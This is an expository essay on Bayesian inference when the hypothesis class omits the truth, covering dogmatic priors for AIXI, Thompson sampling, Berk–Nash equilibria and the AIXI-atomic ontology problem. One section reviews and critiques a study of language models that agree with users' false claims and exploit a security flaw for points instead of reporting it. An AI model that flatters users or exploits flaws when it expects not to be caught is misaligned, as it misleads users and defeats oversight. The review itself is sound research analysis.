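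The agent's estimate of a mean can be off by any amount. Suppose a lottery ticket pays a million with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so its mean payment is 10,000. Hypothesis A gives the million a probability of 0.001 and nothing a probability of 0.999. Hypothesis B gives the million the correct probability of 0.01, but gives a payment of 1 a probability of 0.49 and nothing a probability of 0.5. B's mean is almost exactly right, but B is wrong about the common outcomes, so its divergence from the truth is 0.68 nats, compared with 0.014 for A. Belief therefore settles on A, whose mean is 1,000. Replacing the million with a billion leaves both divergences unchanged and makes A's error a thousand times larger.

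KL divergence ignores the size of a payment, but it is extremely sensitive to probabilities near zero. If a hypothesis is certain and correct on 99 steps out of 100, but gives a probability of $10^{-100}$ to what happens on the remaining step, it loses 230 nats on that step. Its average loss is then 2.3 nats per step, more than three times the loss from blind guessing between two outcomes. Jewson warns that a single outlier, or a small change in how a model treats rare events, can therefore lead to very different conclusions.

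The fourth failure is that the agent can become confident in a wrong value for a hidden quantity. For example, an agent infers the temperature of a room from two thermometers, and all its hypotheses assume that both are accurate apart from random errors of about one degree. In fact, one reads four degrees too high. The posterior settles two degrees above the true temperature, halfway between the two sets of readings. After 50 readings from each thermometer, the agent is confident of this value to within about a tenth of a degree.

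The last item on the list is causal structure. Suppose storms follow 90% of days when the barometer falls and 10% of other days, because low air pressure causes both the fall and the storm. The agent has only two hypotheses: that the falling needle causes the storm, and that the two are unrelated. If the needle falls on half of all days, the causal hypothesis has an average log loss of 0.33 nats per day and the other at least 0.69, so the agent soon believes that barometers cause storms. Its forecasts are excellent as long as nobody moves the needle, but if someone pushes it down, the agent predicts a storm with 90% probability even though the push has no effect on the weather.

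### A class large enough for luck

In all these cases the agent ends up with a hypothesis as close to the truth as any it has, but in large classes it can fail to. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, prove this for an agent that has to predict a label, 0 or 1, from an infinite list of clues. Each clue has one classifier, which predicts the label the clue indicates. The first classifier is wrong on a random 20% of examples. All the others are worse. They are correct on easy examples but guess independently of one another on hard ones, so if 70% of examples are hard, each is wrong on 35% of all examples.

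To apply Bayes' rule, the agent needs probabilities, so it assumes that each classifier's error rate is the same for every example. This conversion is standard, but here it makes the class misspecified. On an easy example, the other clues all agree and together reveal the label, and no single classifier with a fixed error rate can represent this. The hypothesis closest to the truth is the good classifier with an error rate of 20%.

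After 1,000 examples, the good classifier has made about 200 errors, and its log loss is about $1000 \times H(0.2) \approx 722$ bits, where $H(\mu) = -\mu \log_2 \mu - (1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu)$. Any given bad classifier has a probability of about $2^{-700}$ of guessing all 700 or so hard examples correctly. But the list is infinite, and one of the first $2^{700}$ entries has probably made no errors. The theorem assumes a prior that falls slowly, giving the $k$-th classifier a weight of about $1/k$, so this classifier's prior penalty is about 700 bits. It therefore overtakes the good one by about 22 bits, and then gets 35% of new examples wrong.

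As the sample grows, that classifier starts to make more errors, and a luckier one further down the list replaces it. Both penalties grow in proportion to the sample, so the good classifier never catches up. Grünwald and Langford show that the Bayesian classifier's error rate stays above the best available one however much data it receives, by up to about 0.16 when the best rate is 0.2. This happens even if the prior gives the good classifier 99% of the weight. If the corresponding hypothesis were exactly true, any positive weight would be enough for convergence.

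Each mistake adds at least one bit of loss, so the regret bound implies that the long-run frequency of mistakes can't exceed $H(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the best classifier's error rate. If that error rate is 1%, the limit is about 8%.

The data contain enough information to find the good classifier. A rule called the Occam's Razor Bound uses the same prior $P(c)$ and picks the classifier with the smallest value of

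$$\text{error rate on the sample} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln (1/P(c)) + \ln m}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of examples. After 1,000 examples, the lucky classifier scores about 0.50. The good one scores about 0.26 if its prior weight is 1/2.

According to Grünwald and Langford, theorems like Berk's typically assume that the class is either simple, such as a finite class, or convex, meaning that any mixture of members is also a member. These theorems don't apply here because the class is too rich and is missing some mixtures of its members. Grünwald and Langford concede that their conversion from classifiers to probabilities has mostly been applied to classifiers with real-valued outputs, and they leave open whether the result extends to those.

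### Easy data that do damage

Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same trouble in linear regression, which is far more common in practice. The task is to predict a number $Y$ from up to 50 input variables. The hypotheses are linear formulas with any number of inputs from 0 to 50, plus normally distributed noise with the same variance everywhere. In the misspecified experiment, the computer tosses a fair coin for each data point. On tails, it draws the inputs at random and sets $Y$ to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, it sets the inputs and $Y$ to exactly zero. The class contains the right formula, and the all-zero points lie exactly on it, so the only false assumption is that the noise variance is the same everywhere.

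With that one false assumption, the Bayesian agent did badly on average over 30 runs. It put its weight on formulas with far too many inputs and was overconfident about its own accuracy. Its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best formula until about the hundredth point. The agent then recovered slowly, and much more slowly when the class allowed 100 inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect, but have not proved, that it would never recover if the number of inputs were unlimited. In a control experiment with equal noise everywhere, the agent did very well, and extra inputs made no difference.

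The mixture's log loss, meanwhile, was better than that of the best single hypothesis. A mixture of many complicated formulas can have a small variance at zero, where half the data are, and a larger one elsewhere, which no single hypothesis in the class can do. This improves its log loss at zero by more than its poor predictions of $Y$ worsen it elsewhere. In the published version, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) call this hypercompression and blame it for the failure. Near-optimal log loss implies near-optimal squared error for each single hypothesis in the class, but not for mixtures. Standard Bayes is therefore still the right choice for anyone who cares only about log loss.

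The agent could have used its own prior to detect the problem. By about the ninetieth data point of one run, the mixture had an advantage over the best hypothesis so large that its probability under the prior was below $e^{-30}$. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study.

### Weakening each update

Their remedy is to learn more slowly. They raise the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

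$$w_\eta(\nu \mid x_{1:n}) \propto w(\nu)\, \nu(x_{1:n})^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the weights never move. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses $\eta$ from the data. For each candidate value, it takes the observations in order and averages the hypotheses' separate log losses at each one, using the current weights. It then selects the $\eta$ with the lowest total. This total is the expected loss of a predictor that draws one hypothesis at random according to the weights and uses only that hypothesis's forecast, so pooling the forecasts doesn't lower it. A Bayesian would naturally choose $\eta$ by the pooled forecast's log loss, but that gives values close to 1 and doesn't help.

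In the regression experiments, SafeBayes came close to standard Bayes when the model was correct and did far better when it was wrong. In a variant with polynomial formulas and 100 data points, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4. Common alternatives, including several forms of cross-validation, had severe problems on the same data. The supporting theory is less complete. Grünwald's earlier convergence theorem requires a limit on how much the hypotheses' probabilities can differ, and regression with normal noise violates this requirement. The theorem also applies to an average of all the posteriors so far.

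Weakening the updates doesn't add the missing hypothesis. With the 0.3 and 0.6 coins and a learning rate of 0.1, the log odds still drift towards 0.6, but by only 0.0067 per toss. With 0.4 and 0.6, they still follow a random walk with smaller steps. After 10,000 tosses the typical odds are about 57 to 1, which is much more reasonable than $10^{17}$, but they grow without limit for any fixed positive learning rate.

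Later statisticians have developed methods of choosing the learning rate for different purposes. Jewson lists some that aim for intervals that contain the true value as often as claimed, and reports that a single learning rate cannot in general achieve this for every parameter at once. Other methods replace the log loss in the formula for the posterior with a loss that suits the task, such as the number of misclassified examples. When the model is wrong, such a posterior settles on different parameters from the KL-closest ones. That may be what the user wants, but the user then has to choose the scale of the loss. A commenter on the blog post about overconfidence suggests "bagged" posteriors, which average the posteriors from many random resamplings of the data. For the 0.4 and 0.6 coins, with 10,000 tosses and a surplus of 100 heads, bagging would reduce the weight on 0.6 from near certainty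 to about 84%.

### An agent built from context trees

MC-AIXI-CTW, the game-learning approximation of AIXI that Hutter credits to Veness and colleagues (2011), uses a hypothesis class with severe but well-defined limits. Each of its context trees reads the history as bits, starting with the most recent and going further back only where that helps. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf with its own probability for the next bit. For example, a tree might check only the last bit if it was a 1, but the last three if it was a 0.

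The number of possible trees grows very fast with the maximum depth, from 26 at a maximum depth of three to 458,330 at a maximum depth of five. An algorithm called context tree weighting nevertheless computes the mixture over all of them exactly, in time proportional to the maximum depth for each new bit. It estimates the probability at each leaf from the counts of zeros and ones seen there, so it isn't restricted to two wrong coin biases, and its estimate at a leaf that receives fair coin flips converges to 1/2.

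The class can therefore represent any fixed dependence of the next bit on recent bits within its maximum depth, although a complicated dependence needs many leaves and a lot of data for each leaf. TicTacToe suits such a class if the agent sees the board, because the current position contains all the relevant information.

Even a simple world can lie outside the hypothesis class. Suppose a lamp shows red or green at random at every step, and the reward is 1 if the lamp was green 20 steps earlier and 0 otherwise. If the trees reach back only 10 steps, every context they can distinguish is followed by a reward of 1 half the time. The agent settles on a probability of 1/2 and loses one bit per reward forever, even though every reward is predictable. Deeper trees would solve this case, but no fixed depth is enough for a world where the reward comes only at square-numbered steps (1, 4, 9, 16 and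 so on). The gaps between rewards eventually exceed any depth, and the context just before a reward is then the same string of zeros as in the middle of a gap. A program of a few lines can generate these rewards, so AIXI's universal class includes this world.

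## Choosing actions with a class that omits the truth

An agent can predict every percept correctly and still act badly at every step. The agent with two levers stops pulling the right lever after a single reward of 0, though that lever would have given 1 on every later pull. It then pulls only the left lever, which all three of its hypotheses correctly predict will give 0.4. From then on its log loss is zero, but it receives 0.6 less reward at every step than the right lever would have given.

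### Loss counts only the actions taken

The regret bound compares forecasters on the percepts the agent received. The agent chooses using the mixture's predictions for every candidate action, but it sees the outcome of only the one it takes. Wrong predictions about the other actions add nothing to its prediction loss, and it never sees the evidence that would correct them.

One might hope for a similar bound on reward, so that the agent earns nearly as much as if it had trusted the best hypothesis in its class from the start. The proof doesn't carry over. We can score every forecaster on the same symbols, but a different policy would have led to different percepts, and the history doesn't contain them. Write $V_\nu^\pi$ for the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V_\nu^*$ for the value of the best policy there. Dominance then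 gives

$$V_\xi^* \ge w(\nu)\, V_\nu^*$$

This is a lower bound on the reward the agent expects under its own mixture, not on the reward it actually receives.

AIXI's policy is Bayes-optimal, which means that it has the highest value under $\xi$. This is true by definition, even if the class omits the truth, because Bayes-optimality depends only on $\xi$. A further result relates $\xi$ to the true environment $\mu$, and its proof requires $\mu$ to have positive weight. While AIXI follows its own policy $\pi$, the difference $V_\xi^\pi - V_\mu^\pi$ goes to zero, so the agent's forecast of its own future reward becomes accurate. But AIXI doesn't generally learn the value of actions it never takes, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

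### Priors that lock in a policy

Leike and Hutter show how bad this can get even in the realizable case. Pick any computable policy $\pi$, for example "do nothing". Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. Now build a new mixture:

$$\xi' = \tfrac12 \nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\, \xi$$

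This mixture is still universal, because it gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, rescaling the two weights puts 99% on the punishing environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule doesn't change these weights. Deviating is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, which makes it worth less than 0.01 overall. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

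The change of prior barely affects a predictor. Since $\xi'$ is at least 0.005 times $\xi$, the predictor's total loss on any sequence rises by at most 7.6 bits. For the agent, the same change can replace near-perfect behaviour with almost any other. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. An agent with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ then does worse than random guessing. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can make the agent pull the same arm forever, and this can be any arm that sometimes gives a reward.

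Leike and Hutter also prove that, for any computable policy, some universal prior gives AIXI almost the same value as that policy in every environment, including uncomputable ones. AIXI is therefore vulnerable to a dogmatic prior whether or not its class contains the true environment. In his thesis, Leike adapts the construction to classes that don't contain their own mixture. He gives each environment a copy that punishes deviation from the policy, and moves most of the environment's prior weight to that copy.

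Two older arguments for AIXI's optimality are also weak. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every policy, because for any other policy we compare it with, the class contains an environment that gives the first policy reward 1 forever and the other reward 0 forever from the moment they first disagree. AIXI also maximizes the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which is the value $V_\xi^\pi$. But this measure depends on the universal machine, and for any chosen margin, there is a machine on which a policy that does nothing scores within that margin of the maximum.

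Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, so one could object that nobody would choose them, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine would still leave us to decide which reference machine is natural. This requirement would also do little to exclude dogmatic priors for simple policies, because the translations need little more than a description of $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$.

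AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it cares only about the next reward, because later punishment can't deter it. The Bayes-optimal policy also becomes optimal in worlds where the agent can see the current state and can always get from any state to any other, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes. In general, though, the agent discounts the future and has to start collecting reward early, so it may never explore enough to overcome its prior.

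### Exploring by sampling a hypothesis

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats this diagnosis and names Thompson sampling as a remedy. A Thompson-sampling agent draws one environment at random according to the posterior weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent keeps each draw for one effective horizon, which is long enough to cover almost all of the discounted future. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight.

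Under the dogmatic prior above, AIXI never deviates from $\pi$. A Thompson-sampling agent draws an environment other than the punishing one about once in a hundred draws. Eventually it draws one whose optimal policy deviates from $\pi$, and it follows that policy. If the rewards then continue, the weight of the punishing environment drops to zero permanently.

Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment $\mu$ in a countable class,

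$$\mathbf{E}\big[V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi_T}\big] \to 0$$

where $\pi_T$ is the Thompson-sampling policy and both values start from the history so far. The proof relies on $\mu$ being in the class at several points. The posterior weights settle down on histories that the mixture itself would generate, and dominance over $\mu$ carries this over to histories that $\mu$ generates. The same kind of argument shows that the environments with substantial weight come to agree about what the agent's policy will lead to. The last ingredient is that the weight of $\mu$ almost surely never goes to zero. The agent therefore never stops drawing $\mu$, or environments it can't tell apart from $\mu$, and so keeps trying what would be best in the true world.

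This guarantee gives no rate of convergence, and it allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as their probability shrinks. It also doesn't discourage the agent from entering traps. Once the agent is in a trap, every action is equally bad and therefore counts as optimal, and to be optimal in every environment, an agent has to try all the traps in case one hides a reward. Leike and colleagues show that the average undiscounted reward lost per step goes to zero, but only if the world allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting is well behaved.

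An agent can lose a lot of reward by exploring, even without traps. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.999, exactly one of 1,000 other arms always gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent that discounts moderately stays on the first arm and loses 1 unit of reward in total. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 500 units.

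### Actions that select the wrong model

When the class omits the truth, there is no guarantee that a useful hypothesis keeps its posterior weight. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) introduced the equilibrium concept of that name, which economists have used to study players with wrong models of their situation. Under Berk's theorem, belief settles on the hypotheses closest to the source of the data, but the theorem assumes that the observer doesn't influence the data. An agent's data depend on its actions, so which hypothesis is closest depends on them too.

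For a single agent, let $\sigma(x)$ be the share of the time that it takes action $x$. Write $Q(\cdot \mid x)$ for the true probabilities of the outcomes after $x$, and $Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for those under hypothesis $\theta$. The divergence that matters is

$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\, D\big(Q(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

An action with $\sigma(x) = 0$ contributes nothing to the sum, however wrong the hypothesis is about it. The behaviour $\sigma$ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief makes $\sigma$ optimal and puts all its weight on hypotheses that minimise $K(\sigma, \theta)$. In such an equilibrium, the agent's actions produce data that favour a particular wrong model, and those actions are optimal under that model.

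Consider an agent with two arms and two hypotheses. Each pull pays 1 or nothing.

| | Chance that A pays | Chance that B pays | Divergence per pull of A | Divergence per pull of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.335 |
| H2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.105 | 0.026 |
| Truth | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent maximizes the expected payment on its next pull, it pulls A whenever H1 has more than 5/6 of the weight. Suppose it starts with 99% on H1. It pulls A, which pays 40% of the time. This rate is closer to the 50% predicted by H1 than to the 20% predicted by H2, so the log odds in favour of H1 rise by about 0.085 per pull on average. An early run of failures may still make the agent switch to B, but there is roughly a 70% chance that it never tries B. In that case it earns 0.4 per pull forever, half of what B would pay. Its total log loss never exceeds that of H1 by more than 0.01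 nats.

Always pulling A is thus an equilibrium. So is always pulling B, because the rewards from B favour H2, and under H2 the agent should pull B. Which equilibrium the agent reaches depends on its prior and the luck of the first few pulls.

Planning ahead doesn't give the agent much reason to try B. Within its class, the agent is uncertain only about whether H1 or H2 is true, and pulling A distinguishes them slightly better than pulling B would. Thompson sampling doesn't reliably help either. After 1,000 pulls of A, the weight of H2 is usually below $10^{-25}$, so the agent will almost certainly never draw H2 again. In the realizable case, the true environment would have kept its weight, but here H2 is also false, and it predicts arm A worse than H1 does.

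Adding the truth to the class lets the agent escape this trap. The true hypothesis has zero divergence on arm A, so its log weight rises relative to H1's by an average of 0.020 nats per pull. Even if its initial weight is a thousandth of H1's, B looks better after only about 270 pulls on average. The agent then switches to B, and the payments it receives confirm that choice.

The cure works because H1 is wrong about A as well as B. If A really gave a reward 50% of the time, H1 would be right about everything the agent sees, and the true hypothesis would never gain weight relative to H1. Esponda and Pouzo show that a Berk–Nash equilibrium with the truth in the class is always a self-confirming equilibrium, an older concept in which beliefs match everything the player observes but may be wrong about actions it doesn't take. The dogmatic prior produces beliefs of this kind. The Berk–Nash equilibrium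 becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which players act on correct beliefs, only if the best-fitting hypotheses also agree about the untried actions.

### Behaviour that never settles

Now let the true chances be 0.25 for A and 0.45 for B, with only H1 and H2 in the class. The agent should pull A under H1 and B under H2. But pulling A favours H2, because 0.25 is close to H2's value of 0.2, and pulling B favours H1, because 0.45 is close to H1's value of 0.4. Each arm's results therefore push the agent toward the other arm. The weight of H1 hovers around 5/6, and the agent pulls A about 51% of the time. Its average reward is about 0.35 per pull, whereas always pulling B would average 0.45.

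Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists, under technical conditions such as finite sets of actions and outcomes, but the agent may have to mix actions in this way. In their example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and would sell 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one. He believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but every line he considers possible is too flat. If he charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, so raising the price looks profitable. If he charges 10, the best-fitting lines predict sales of more than 26 units at the low price, so he wants to cut it again. In the only equilibrium, he charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36, and earns only about 2% less revenue than he could have.

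An agent with a false model can still act optimally if the model is right about the comparison that the decision depends on. In another of their examples, a worker under a progressive income tax wrongly believes that each extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate. The rate she learns equals the true average rate on extra income at her level of effort, so she works exactly the right amount. A worker who believes, also wrongly, that tax is simply proportional to income learns the average rate on all income, which is lower, and works too much.

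Their main theorem about learning is that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They assume that players maximise only the current period's payoff and that small random shocks perturb the payoffs. AIXI plans ahead, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it.

For behaviour that never settles, Esponda and Pouzo later introduced Berk–Nash rationalizability. A set of actions is self-justifying if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of actions in the set. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to such a set. In the cycling example, the set containing both arms is self-justifying, but neither arm is on its own. We can find all rationalizable actions by starting with every action and repeatedly removing those that are not optimal under any belief that best fits the data from some mixture of the remaining actions,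 until no more can be removed. Under certain assumptions about how beliefs and choices converge, a Bayesian learner almost surely takes only rationalizable actions in the long run.

### A test on language models

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. It claims that sycophancy, hallucination and strategic deception are rational for a system with a misspecified model of the world, and that better rewards alone may therefore not remove them.

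In their model of sycophancy, the system either agrees with a user's false statement or corrects it. Agreement earns approval with probability $p_S$, and correction with probability $p_H$. The system's hypotheses put the two on a single scale, so that if agreement succeeds with probability $\theta$, correction succeeds with probability $1 - \theta$. If it agrees a share $\pi$ of the time, its best-fitting value is

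$$\theta^* = \pi\, p_S + (1 - \pi)(1 - p_H)$$

Suppose agreement really succeeds 60% of the time and correction 90%. A system that always agrees learns that $\theta = 0.6$ and infers that correction would succeed only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. Always correcting is also an equilibrium. If both probabilities are below one half, the system cycles, as with the two arms. Honesty is the only rationalizable behaviour if correction succeeds more than half the time and agreement less than half ($p_H > 0.5 > p_S$), whereas a system that knew both probabilities would be honest whenever $p_H > p_S$. Xu and colleagues obtain their hallucination result by relabelling the two actions as fluent falsehood and truth.

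The experiment tested this on six models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini-2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. A simulated user stated a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose between agreeing and correcting the user. The model's instructions were to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1 and to learn from the history which choice earned it. The reward probabilities formed a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point. The models' weights stayed fixed, and each model saw only its ten most recent interactions.

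The results match the predicted map quite well. When only honesty was usually rewarded, the median rate of agreement in the last ten steps was near zero for all six models, and when only agreement was usually rewarded, it was near 100%. When both were usually rewarded, the runs differed widely, as expected with two equilibria. When both were rarely rewarded, the models switched actions most often.

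This match is weaker evidence for the theory than Xu and colleagues take it to be. They compare the results with those of an agent that already knows the reward probabilities, but many learners without that knowledge would produce a similar map. For example, the rule "repeat the last action if it was rewarded, otherwise switch" uses no model of the world. It switches 80% of the time if both actions are rewarded 20% of the time, and 20% of the time if both are rewarded 80% of the time. If honesty is rewarded 90% of the time and agreement 10%, it chooses agreement at only one step in ten. The experiment also didn't measure whether the models place agreement and honesty on a single scale. The theorems describe long-run behavior, which a memory of ten interactions approximates poorly.

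The second experiment concerned deception. At each step a model could report a security flaw for a sure 10 points, or exploit it and gain 100 points if undetected but lose 100 if caught. Exploiting has the higher expected payoff if the chance of being caught is below 0.45. In the theory, the model can consider only a certain range of values for this chance. If the whole range is below 0.45, it exploits forever, however often it is caught, and if the whole range is above 0.45, it never exploits. If the range includes values on both sides and the true risk is high, honesty is an equilibrium, but exploiting remains rationalizable, because a model that never exploits never gets evidence against a low estimate of the risk. This last result holds even if the range contains the true risk, so it doesn't depend on misspecification.

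Xu and colleagues varied the true risk from 0 to 1 in eleven steps, again with ten runs of 50 steps for each model and condition. Models in the overconfident condition exploited nearly 100% of the time, even when they were certain to be caught. In the pessimistic condition they almost never did, even at zero risk. In the intermediate condition the rate of exploitation fell as the risk rose, but often stayed above zero at risks well past 0.45.

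However, the instructions imposed the limits on belief. They told the overconfident models that the risk was below 10% and that they rarely updated this estimate, "even after failures". They told the pessimistic models that the risk was above 90% and that safety was their highest priority, which changes the goal as well as the belief. They required the intermediate models to keep their estimates between 0.10 and 0.60. The experiment therefore shows that these models follow such instructions despite contrary evidence, but not that training leaves language models with hypothesis classes of this kind.

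Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should limit what a system can believe, so that it can't form the optimistic beliefs that would justify deception. Such a limit works much like a deliberately chosen dogmatic prior. It still restricts the system's actions when the punishment the system expects doesn't exist, so the designer has to be right about which actions to rule out. In the experiment's zero-risk condition, the pessimistic models kept taking 10 points per step when exploiting would have earned 100 every time.

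## Why the best-fitting hypothesis can be a simulator of the real physics

If the universes in a hypothesis class are rich enough to contain computers, one of those computers can simulate a physics that the class doesn't allow. A hypothesis that includes such a computer can predict percepts as well as the real physics would, even though it describes a different world. An agent that settles on this hypothesis predicts well but has false beliefs about nearly everything that causes its percepts.

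### AIXI-atomic

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment. In the example, programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They want an agent that makes diamond, so they restrict its hypotheses to universes of classical atoms, in which a program can count the diamonds. This agent, AIXI-atomic, weighs hypotheses and plans as AIXI does, but its hypothesis class limits the length and running time of each simulated universe. Arbital takes these limits from AIXI-tl, which applies them to policies instead of hypotheses.

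The article assumes away two other problems. One is that classical physics fails even for some everyday phenomena. For instance, it implies that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. The article therefore assumes that the simulated physics includes whatever ad hoc rules it needs to reproduce everything the programmers had observed when they built the agent.

The other problem is that a description of a universe full of atoms doesn't specify where the agent is or what it perceives. Every hypothesised universe therefore contains a single hypercomputer, an immensely powerful machine on which the agent runs, and the agent uses a fixed bridging rule to map the universe's state to its percepts. The rule converts the simulated photons that strike a simulated webcam into webcam data. It is the same in every hypothesis, so no experience can change it. The real universe in the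 thought experiment is ours plus one impermeable hypercomputer.

The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments, but none of its hypotheses has a nucleus or a quantum field among its basic objects. According to Arbital, the simplest atomic hypothesis that fits these results will describe an enormous computer made of classical atoms. The computer simulates nuclear and quantum physics and uses the results to control the webcam, which the agent still believes is made of classical atoms. A simulator hypothesis is any hypothesis of this kind, in which a computer built from the physics the class allows simulates the real physics and feeds the result to the agent's sensors.

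The article gives no calculation for this claim, but we can reconstruct one from description lengths.

### When the simulator takes the lead

Suppose the prior gives a hypothesis $\nu$ with a description of $L(\nu)$ bits the weight $2^{-L(\nu)}$. After $n$ percepts, the hypothesis with the most posterior weight is the one with the smallest total

$$L(\nu) + \big(\text{log loss of } \nu \text{ on the first } n \text{ percepts}\big)$$

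Each bit of difference between two totals changes the odds by a factor of two.

One competitor is the direct account, in which the atoms around the agent are roughly where they seem to be and there is no hidden computer. This account has no mechanism for quantum results. Let $d$ be the average number of bits per percept that it loses beyond what the real physics would lose. Suppose one percept in 500 records a quantum experiment, and the direct account gives the actual result about a thousandth of the probability that quantum mechanics gives it. The direct account loses about 10 extra bits every 500 percepts, so $d \approx 0.02$.

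The simulator hypothesis has no extra loss, but its description is $c$ bits longer. These bits specify the layout of the computer, the program for the real physics and a read-out, which finds the agent's sensors in the simulated world and sends the right photons to the webcam outside. The extra cost of the direct account after $n$ percepts is $dn$ bits, while that of the simulator stays at $c$. The simulator therefore takes the lead after

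$$n = \frac{c}{d}$$

percepts. If $c$ is one million bits and $d$ is 0.02, this takes 50 million percepts, or about 19 days at 30 webcam frames per second. The simulator's initial odds are only $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ to 1, and halfway to the crossover they are still $2^{-500{,}000}$ to 1. The change at the crossover is very fast, though. A thousand percepts later, or about half a minute, the odds in favour of the simulator are a million to one.

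The numbers are invented, but the conclusion requires only that $c$ is finite and $d$ stays above zero. The simulator doesn't have to predict chance events, such as the random clicks of a Geiger counter, because the real physics can't predict them either and $d$ counts only the losses beyond those the real physics also incurs. If the class contains only deterministic universes, the agent represents chance as a mixture of many versions of the simulator, each with different random digits stored in its memory.

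There are also intermediate hypotheses, such as a classical universe with a hidden mechanism that imitates one particular experiment. If this patch adds 5,000 bits to the hypothesis and halves $d$ to 0.01, the patched hypothesis overtakes the unpatched one after 500,000 percepts. The simulator overtakes the patched one only after 99.5 million percepts. AIXI-atomic may therefore collect many patches before it comes to believe in the simulator. But each patch covers a limited range of results, while one program for quantum physics covers all of them. A set of patches that removed the entire extra loss would in effect be a program for computing quantum predictions.

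### A short description of a huge machine

The prior measures simplicity in bits of description, and a large object can have a short description if it is regular. An enormous computer can therefore be the simplest explanation, even though we tend to associate simplicity with small size.

Specifying the position of one atom to one part in a billion along each of three axes takes about 90 bits, so 10,000 atoms scattered at random take 900,000 bits. If those 10,000 atoms are the repeating block of a crystal, the block still takes 900,000 bits, and repeating it $10^{30}$ times in each direction adds at most about 300 bits. The crystal has $10^{94}$ atoms, far more than the observable universe contains, but its description is hardly longer than that of the 10,000 scattered atoms. Computer memory also consists mostly of repeated structure like this.

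The simulated universe can also have a short description, if it consists of a few laws and a simple starting state from which everything else develops. Finding the agent in it need not take many bits either. Specifying one cubic metre of the observable universe and one nanosecond since the Big Bang takes about 360 bits. The read-out also has to identify which particles carry the camera's signal, which may take far more.

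### What the restriction costs in prediction

The invariance theorem, which limits the effect of changing the universal machine to a constant, also applies to AIXI-atomic. We can treat each description of an atomic universe as a program for a special machine $A$, which runs the atomic physics, applies the bridging rule and prints the percepts. Suppose classical atoms can form a universal computer with a display in front of the webcam. Then for every ordinary program $p$ there is an atomic universe in which that computer runs $p$. Its description consists of $p$ and a fixed number of bits, $c_A$, for the computer and its display. The universal mixture gives $p$ the weight $2^{-|p|}$, and the atomic mixture gives this universe the weight $2^{-|p|-c_A}$. Adding up over all programs, we get

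$$\xi_A(x_{1:n}) \ge 2^{-c_A}\, \xi(x_{1:n}) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad -\log_2 \xi_A(x_{1:n}) \le -\log_2 \xi(x_{1:n}) + c_A$$

for every sequence of percepts, where $\xi_A$ is the atomic mixture and $\xi$ the universal one. The same inequality holds for any fixed sequence of actions. The constant $c_A$ is smaller than $c$, because the universal mixture also has to include a program for the real physics.

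Even if $c_A$ were a million bits, the average extra loss over the first year of webcam frames would be at most about 0.001 bits per frame. Restricting the hypotheses to classical atoms therefore increases the agent's total prediction loss by a bounded amount, but it completely changes what the agent believes exists.

AIXI-atomic's learning problem is realizable, at least if the real physics is computable. The simulator gives the same percept probabilities as the real physics, so the true environment has positive weight and Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies. But the class lacks the right ontology, meaning the right kinds of basic object. AIXI can't tell two hypotheses apart if they agree about every percept under every sequence of actions, but the difference between them matters for AIXI-atomic because its goal refers to atoms.

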